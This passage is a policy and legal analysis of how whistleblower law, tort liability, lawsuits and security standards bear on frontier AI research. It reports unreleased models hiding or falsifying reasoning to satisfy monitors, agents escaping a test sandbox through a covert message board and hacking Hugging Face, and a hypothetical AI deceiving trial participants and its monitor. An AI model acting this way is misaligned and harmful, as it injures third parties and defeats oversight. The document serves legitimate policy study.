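In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" (quoted by LawAI) while many AI risks were unregulated. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The episode helped persuade legislators to write the federal bill.

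Two employees who resigned in the autumn of 2026 gave sharper warnings. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

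Robinson's criticism is important because regulators and the public rely on reports like the ones he oversaw. But an inspector cannot find a broken culture in a log, as they might find a specific violation. Outsiders could weigh both men's judgements only by how much they trusted them. Their departures drew a great deal of attention to AI risk but gave authorities no obvious breach to pursue.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy monitors. Some employees thought the problems could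 be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

That last option would increase a government's dependence on insiders, because outsiders could no longer test the best models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

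The number of sources makes the general picture credible, but a reader cannot tell which model failed which test or how badly, which an investigator would need to know. The public learned the most from disclosures to journalists, which have the weakest protection under American whistleblower law. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly protects them.

Official channels have the opposite problem, because a confidential report may lead to action that outsiders never hear about. Retaliation is also difficult to prove when a company has another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes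 someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise.

### Would rewards bring better tips?

Financial regulators pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. The SEC gives a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that defrauded the government and keep a share of the money recovered.

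These schemes bring in a lot of money. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes nearly $53 billion, about 70% of federal civil fraud recoveries from 1987 to 2023, to whistleblower tips. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the figure, and the total does not show how many whistleblowers would have come forward without a reward.

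Comparisons between industries suggest that financial rewards lead more employees to report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where government spending makes False Claims Act rewards widely available, against 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), found that stronger financial incentives under the Act were associated with more lawsuits and with a higher share that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

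The number of tips is a poor guide to their quality. The SEC received about 3,000 whistleblower tips in its 2012 financial year and nearly 25,000 in 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. A small state office could spend weeks reviewing submissions from a source like that.

AI law also lacks the large fines that pay for whistleblower awards. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* confirms that the federal bill has no reward scheme. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000 at the SEC's rates, which is less than most Anthropic engineers receive in shares each year. Under the EU AI Act, a 3% fine on a company with €20 billion in turnover could reach €600 million, and a 10% award of €60 million would be large enough to affect an employee's decision to report. But the EU offers no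 such award, and a very large one might tempt an employee to delay reporting a small breach until it grew.

A securities case is the more immediate route to a reward. Anthropic is now a listed company, and it told investors that it might imminently meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. An employee of any listed developer can go to the SEC if they believe the company has misled shareholders about the speed of its research. But the SEC would act to protect investors. It has no power to slow the research, and it would have no grounds to punish a company that accurately disclosed a reckless pace.

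### Fewer people left to notice

Automation threatens all of these schemes because it removes witnesses. When people write the training code, dozens of them may know that a new model was put to work too early. If AI agents write it and 20 reviewers approve it, far fewer people know, and the company can more easily identify who talked. Other agents might flag the breach, but their warnings would go into the company's own logs.

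Suppose a tenth of the people who see a breach care a great deal about safety and each have a 20% chance of reporting it, while everyone else has a 1% chance. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is as follows.

| People who see the breach | Safety-minded staff stay | Safety-minded staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 60% |
| 20 | 47% | 17% |

The percentages are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the table shows why departures reduce the chance of a report more in an automated laboratory. The group of 100 is still more likely than not to produce a report after its safety-minded staff leave. In the group of 20, the departure of two people cuts the chance by nearly two-thirds.

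This is the difficulty with the advice of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026). But people who follow it stop contributing their labour to the race, and they can speak more freely once the company no longer pays their salary. Coxon probably drew more attention by leaving than he would have by filing an internal complaint. Staying can also do harm if having worried experts on staff reassures the public but changes nothing inside the company.

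An employee who leaves can't see later breaches, and what they know goes out of date within a generation or two of models. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for someone who sees little of the research and whose warnings managers ignore than for one of the few reviewers with access to the training logs. Regulators could recover some of the lost information by offering departing safety staff a confidential interview. SB 53 would need clearer terms to make those interviews safe, because its definition of a covered employee does not mention former staff, while the federal bill expressly protects them.

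## Why tort liability barely reaches research inside laboratories

An engineer who can prove that her employer broke its own waiting period has no claim for damages unless the company punishes her for speaking up. Outsiders usually have no claim either under tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them. In principle, tort law suits AI well, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to decide in advance how fast research may go. But a tort claim normally requires an injury, and research inside a laboratory can go on for years without injuring anyone.

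### Negligence when nobody is hurt

The usual claim for carelessness is negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm. In the earlier example, a developer uses a new model to work on its training code on day three of a 14-day wait. Suppose the new code helps it finish its next model a month early.

A duty of care generally extends to anyone whom careless conduct might foreseeably injure. A laboratory can foresee that an agent with internet access might damage somebody's server, so it probably owes the owner reasonable care. It is much harder to say who would be owed a duty not to improve training code too quickly, because the possible victims are everyone alive, and courts are wary of duties that broad.

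*Breach* depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If starting early added a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm was $10 million, and the developer should have waited if waiting would have cost less than that. But no expert could show that the chance was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in a million, which would make the expected harm only $1 million. The developer could also argue that its rivals don't wait. A jury may well find that persuasive, although it isn't a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless.

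*Causation* is even harder to prove. If a later model does cause a disaster, the victims must show that it would not have happened without the early start, and that the connection is close enough for the law to recognise. By then agents may have rewritten the code several times, and a competitor might have reached the same capability a month later anyway. Gabriel Weil, one of the strongest advocates of AI liability, accepts this limit in *The limits of liability* (2024). He gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its training, which helps weaker laboratories catch up and pushes the leaders to hurry. He thinks no court could sensibly make that developer pay for an accident at another laboratory.

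*Harm* is missing in the example, and courts rarely compensate people for risk alone. California lets people exposed to toxic chemicals recover the cost of medical checks before they fall ill, but they must prove the exposure, and an improvement to training code does not expose anyone to anything.

### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, plaintiffs do not have to prove breach. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care and which few people carry on. Frontier research meets the second condition better than chatbots do, because only a handful of companies do it. The first condition is more difficult for plaintiffs, because arguing that better containment would have prevented an accident amounts to alleging ordinary negligence. Strict liability fits if they argue that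 no precaution would have been enough, but they still need an injury and proof of its cause.

Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products, but a company that uses a model only for its own research has not sold it. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, can include counts of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance because it concerns ChatGPT, which the public uses. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists these among ten counts. Logs from an unreleased model might be evidence of how a defect got into a product, but the claim would still be about the product. Product liability therefore gives developers a small extra reason not to release their strongest models.

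### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, research did injure an outsider when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model's hacking ability. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. Its complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own technical report and on an investigation by METR. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint.

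OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous cyber operations. The agents were supposed to have no route to the internet, only an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. They turned the tool into a covert message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents soon built another message board. On 10 and 11 July they used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part.

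The elements of negligence look much stronger here. OpenAI could foresee that agents trained to hack might attack someone, and resuming the tests after two days is good evidence of breach. Technical records connect the agents to the intrusion, and Hugging Face had to deal with the damage. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group making the same point, that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

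Hugging Face had not sued when LASST filed its complaint against OpenAI. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face the "obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were structural reasons it had not acted. LASST seeks no damages and asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from gaining unauthorised access to computers, including through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the court granted the order, OpenAI could comply by building a better sandbox (a sealed testing environment) and continue the same research at the same speed.

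### Public nuisance and unfair competition

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. His two legal theories, public nuisance and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, depend less on an injured person coming forward. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safe use of a road, and the state can ask a court to end it. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

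The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on research more than on any product. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that it learned of an attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk, and cites the push for recursive self-improvement as a reason for more oversight. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has found the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

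If California wins, the court could require monitoring and containment before tests begin, which would slow some research. The case for limiting the pace of research itself is weaker, because a court would struggle to connect a break-in to faster training code the way it can to a missing safeguard.

The civil penalties are also small for conduct like this. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents. A court could impose a much larger penalty by counting every customer whom OpenAI misled about safety, but most of that penalty would punish what the company said about its research rather than the research itself.

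The lawsuit may be more useful as a source of information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, the state can ask the judge to order fuller disclosure.

Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too, but they must show an injury of their own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public about the attack. That may be enough, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

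On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful in their complaint, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

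The hacking claim rests on a statute, because unauthorised access is already a crime in California. No American law forbids recursive self-improvement, so the nonprofits must persuade a court that it is a public nuisance or an unfair practice. They quote executives' warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements help show that the companies foresaw the danger, but they aren't evidence that automated research has caused an injury. A judge who agreed that the hacking was illegal could forbid only the hacking, which seems far more likely than a freeze on the research.

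| Lawsuit | Filed in 2026 | What it could change in research | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | June | No new models without independent oversight | Injunction request pending on 13 November |
| LASST v. OpenAI | 29 September | No unauthorised access by agents | OpenAI disputes it |
| Eight states v. OpenAI (separate suits) | 14 October | Some seek limits on self-improving models | Filed in state courts |
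| Nonprofits v. five companies | 12 November | A halt to new frontier models | No ruling reported by 13 November |
| California v. OpenAI | 16 November | Court-ordered changes to testing and safeguards | OpenAI disputes it |

The suits that eight states filed against OpenAI are mainly about child safety and misleading claims about ChatGPT. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that in some of them, the states also ask courts to restrict self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. So an ordinary consumer case can include a demand about research, though a judge would want to know how the order would protect the consumers in the case.

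Florida's case shows how slowly courts move. The state sued in June, and much of the summer was spent deciding which court should hear the case. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*) and was still waiting in mid-November. In the months since Florida sued, a developer with a 120-day cycle could have built a new generation of models.

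Yet the lawsuit may already have had an effect. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that OpenAI stopped training its strongest models after Florida filed its request, and that a company spokesperson said any restart would depend on extra safeguards. Florida may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also under pressure over the break-in. If it did, the threat of an injunction achieved more than any award of damages has.

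Liability can also discourage companies from slowing AI development together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, reported on 21 September, which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and so may have harmed paying subscribers. A company that slows down alone avoids that claim but risks losing its lead.

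### How much of the expected harm a company would pay

Suppose a company's research has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, which makes the expected harm $10 billion a year. If the company is worth $200 billion, its victims can't collect more than that, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion a year. If victims could prove causation only 30% of the time, that maximum would fall to $0.6 billion.

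The company would therefore bear 6% of the expected harm. It would have a financial reason to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk, but not $1 billion, even though spending $1 billion would leave society $9 billion better off. The inputs are invented, but the example illustrates how much various reforms could achieve.

| Legal position | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|
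| No reform | $0.6 billion |
| $50 billion of insurance on top of the company's own assets | $0.75 billion |
| Victims can always prove causation | $2 billion |
| Money available for the full $1 trillion, causation still provable 30% of the time | $3 billion |
| Full funds and certain proof | $10 billion |

If only one of the two problems is solved, other people still bear at least 70% of the expected harm. Even the last row holds only if courts still function after a $1 trillion disaster.

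### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

Because there is a limit to what a company can pay after a catastrophe, Weil proposes charging it earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It fails to recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and it deceives the AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion to the award as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

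Weil acknowledges that American law is an obstacle to his proposal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual harm. In his example, a company would pay $2 billion in punitive damages for $10 million in harm, a ratio of 200 to 1. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards above single-digit ratios would rarely satisfy the Constitution. At 9 to 1, the punitive damages would be $90 million, or 4.5% of what Weil proposes. The Court also held in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and most of the risk in Weil's example falls on such people. Weil says state courts or legislatures could make the change, but neither can override a constitutional limit.

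Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use tort law mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. They doubt it can handle very large harms and worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. They also point out that legal doctrine develops slowly and that a developer who underestimates the danger may ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Weil replies that liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise wider benefits directly. He would have legislatures set the rules in advance and require insurance, so that an insurer more cautious than the developer also judges the risk.

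The two sides also disagree about who can estimate a catastrophe's probability. Weil says regulators need the same estimate, and must make it earlier than a jury that has seen how a system failed. That is a fair reply for systems that fail visibly, but it helps much less with accelerating research, which could raise the danger for several generations of models without producing an accident for a jury to study. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe, though he sees no strong reason to think they are unlikely.

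The events of 2026 support his assumption that there would be enough warning incidents, since OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control. But his scheme also needs a victim who sues for damages. Neither LASST's suit nor California's asks for damages, so neither gives a jury a chance to award them for the catastrophe that the Hugging Face attack might have become.

Developers could also respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a stronger sandbox might stop every break-in but leave the agents just as willing to attempt one. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer article, and would base punitive damages heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right quantity, but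 a court would find it even harder to measure than the risk itself.

### Insurance, statutory duties and penalties before harm

An insurance mandate could affect research before anyone is hurt if it applied early enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil discusses requiring insurance for training as well as deployment. A developer would then have to satisfy an insurer before beginning a training run, and the insurer could inspect its safeguards or charge more for a riskier plan. The law would also have to require insurance for internal use to cover research agents properly.

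But an insurer cares only about the claims it expects to pay. Under the earlier assumptions, those claims would average $150 million a year on $50 billion of cover, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the danger. Requiring cover for the full $1 trillion might stop the research altogether. The nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites Anthropic's amended share-offering document of 10 November, which warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. A smaller mandate is more practical, mainly because it would bring in another inspector.

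A statutory duty would make some parts of the claim easier to prove. If California enacted the waiting period in SB 27, a developer that started its agents on the third day would have violated the statute. A court could treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence, or even as settling the question of breach, without deciding what a reasonable laboratory does. An injured person would still have to prove causation. The legislature could make that easier by presuming causation when a developer had failed to keep the required logs, but the claim would still require an injury.

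Penalties that apply before harm occurs remove that requirement. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, a $1.2 billion fine would have an expected cost of $0.6 billion for a company that broke the rules, as much as the whole threat of tort damages in the first row of the table. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the expected cost would be $0.5 million, or 1,200 times less. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed larger fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or $100 million if that computing power cost $1 billion. Those fines would have applied only when a breach had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so steady acceleration would probably not have triggered them.

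The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over AI systems under product-liability rules. This would make claims like Florida's easier but would do little about a model that never leaves the laboratory. Like the other pending federal bills, the bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

The civil penalties in the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would reach further into the laboratory. The draft requires testing before internal deployment, so a company could owe a penalty for deploying a model internally before that testing, even if the model never hurt anyone. The draft would not override stronger state laws, so states could probably continue to bring cases like California's.

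## Security for model weights and algorithmic secrets

Unlike fines and lawsuits, which act on the developer that does the research, security acts on the followers who would like to copy it. They could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because whoever holds a copy can run it. They could also steal algorithmic secrets, a developer's unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. A company can protect weights much more easily than these secrets, which it keeps in code, documents and people's heads.

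### Two terabytes against one page

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If its developer keeps it on servers whose only outside link carries at most one gigabyte a day, a thief using the whole link would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to get the model out. If the developer builds a new generation every 120 days, it would have built 16 newer models by then.

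The thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each parameter less precisely. This would cut the theft to 500 days but make the copy somewhat worse. But a slow theft gives the defender time to notice. If monitoring has a 1% chance of spotting the leak each day, the thief has a 0.7% chance of going undetected for 500 days.

A page that describes a training method is about three kilobytes. It would pass through the same link in a quarter of a second, and the same monitoring would miss it 99 times out of 100. An employee who has read the page can also memorize the method and take it out without using the link.

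The cap is harder to maintain on a model with customers. If ten million people each receive 1,000 words a day, the answers total about 60 gigabytes a day. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers and use all of that traffic could steal them in 33 days. A cap works best on an internal model with few users, the kind that also matters most for automated research.

Stolen weights and stolen methods also benefit a thief differently. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, and if the model can do AI research, the thief can use it for that research, limited by the chips they have to run it on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a stolen method is useless to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but can improve every later model for someone who has them. Its example is reinforcement learning from human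 feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer that had stolen this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have made every model it trained much more useful.

At the historical pace of algorithmic progress, stealing a year's worth of new methods could help a follower as much as nearly tripling its chips, so theft is a way around chip controls.

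### RAND's two frameworks

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, extends RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. In the earlier report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues described five classes of attacker and a security level to match each. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote that report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary. The basic defence is to keep the weights in very few places and give very few people access to them. From the second level up, the weights stay on servers and never on a laptop. However, SecurityWeek reported a warning in the study that current methods probably could not secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

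Algorithmic secrets can't be confined to a few servers, because researchers need them to do their jobs. The 2026 framework therefore lists 44 attack methods in nine categories. Four categories cover software and passwords: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, human intelligence (such as bribery, blackmail and seduction), surveillance and network access, physical intrusion, and compromised suppliers.

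Thirty-eight of the 44 attack methods come from the work on weights. Five of the six additions involve people or eavesdropping: former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder, and elicitation, in which a spy uses friendly conversation to get a researcher to reveal something. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less secure place when it encounters a trigger.

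Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a secret's value and the difficulty of stealing it. The idea behind the transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their experts also judged several attacks feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, including exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems and approaching former staff, because these rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

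The evidence for all this is expert judgement. RAND combined a literature search with a workshop and follow-up interviews involving 20 specialists, only one of them listed as an expert in AI research. Nobody tested whether a company at a given security level keeps out the attackers that level is meant to stop.

### What each security level demands

The central method is compartmentalization, in which a company divides its secrets into separate parts and limits who may see each. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also meets the requirements of levels 1 to 3.

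| Level | Attacker it should stop | Compartments | Staff | Communication and workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None | Secure sign-in | Encrypted company systems |
| 2 | A skilled hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal sharing by need to know | Security training, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | No secrets over insecure channels |
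| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million; insiders | Codenames, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | Background screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour | No personal devices or removable drives |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state resources | Separate encryption keys for each | Travel approval, disclosure of relationships, compulsory holidays | No Wi-Fi or outside devices in secure areas; remote work from approved sites only |
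| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Separate staff, facilities and suppliers | Government-style clearance, perhaps housing on site | No remote work; discussion in approved places only |

These levels do not replace the protection of weights, since a stolen model can reveal some of the methods that produced it. A company may still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

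Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who works on training data. Another team has a recipe that trains models with much less compute, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a version that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything.

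At level 4, two people must approve Dr Chen's request, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her if it leaks. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator who isn't cleared for technical details, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people carry it between buildings on a removable drive. An intruder who took over every computer in her department would learn nothing about the recipe, but she would wait a long time for a single answer.

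Research agents make these boundaries harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal one team's methods to anyone who asks the right question. To prevent this, the company would have to limit each agent to one compartment, and would lose some of the benefit of thousands of agents sharing what they learn.

The higher levels also take years to reach. Secure buildings need specialised construction and accreditation, and level 5 may need government help with vetting. Several experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence work thought them essential for defending against a state.

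### Trade-secret law and economic espionage

When security fails, the law can punish the thief. American law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Unpublished weights and training methods should qualify. The owner can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and prosecutors can bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes two kinds of trade secret theft federal crimes.

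Ordinary trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, list this as the first element of the crime.

Neither law gives the owner a monopoly on the idea. A rival that discovers the same method independently, or works it out by studying a product it bought, has not stolen a trade secret. The owner of a stolen method must therefore prove where the rival got it.

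Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with both crimes over AI technology. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports their account. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large models. That December, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

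In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the theft a "calculated breach of trust". On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but upheld the seven for theft, as Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

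In an earlier ruling, which Courthouse News reported, the judge held that espionage did not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors still could not prove that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese state would benefit, although he had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China. The espionage charge will therefore be hard to use against people who steal AI methods to start a company, even if their government later benefits.

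On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) also reports a fine of $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today reports $25,000. With either fine, the total financial penalty is about four or five months' pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. Ding was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

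More than four years passed between the first uploads and the sentence. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, it fell about 90-fold in that time. Supercomputer designs probably become outdated more slowly than training techniques, but a prosecution this slow could not stop a follower from using a stolen method while it was still new.

The United States can also punish companies beyond the reach of its courts. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 authorises sanctions on foreign people and organisations involved in significant trade-secret theft. The government first used it in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities linked to the case, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms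 over AI theft* (2026). Beijing-based MiraclePlus had provided Zhisuan's seed money in return for a stake. The Chinese government strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

Sanctions don't require a trial, so they can take effect faster than a prosecution, though in this case they came seven weeks after the sentencing. They may make investors more careful about founders who advertise a former employer's technology. They will have less effect on a company that doesn't need American banks, customers or suppliers.

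### What laboratories promise and what the law requires

Developers assess their own security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard that included limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which puts it near RAND's level 3 for weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale, recommending level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of a research team. OpenAI's 2025 framework also ties stronger security to more capable models, but uses its own standard.

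These commitments concern weights far more than methods, and a company may not have reached the security level it recommends. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during its autumn delay, which suggests that a self-assessment can miss a lot, although the company hasn't said how many of the issues exposed weights or secrets.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but it sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't mention algorithmic secrets. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident, which developers must report within 15 days, only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a laboratory's best internal model and no one was hurt, the theft alone would not trigger the reporting rule.

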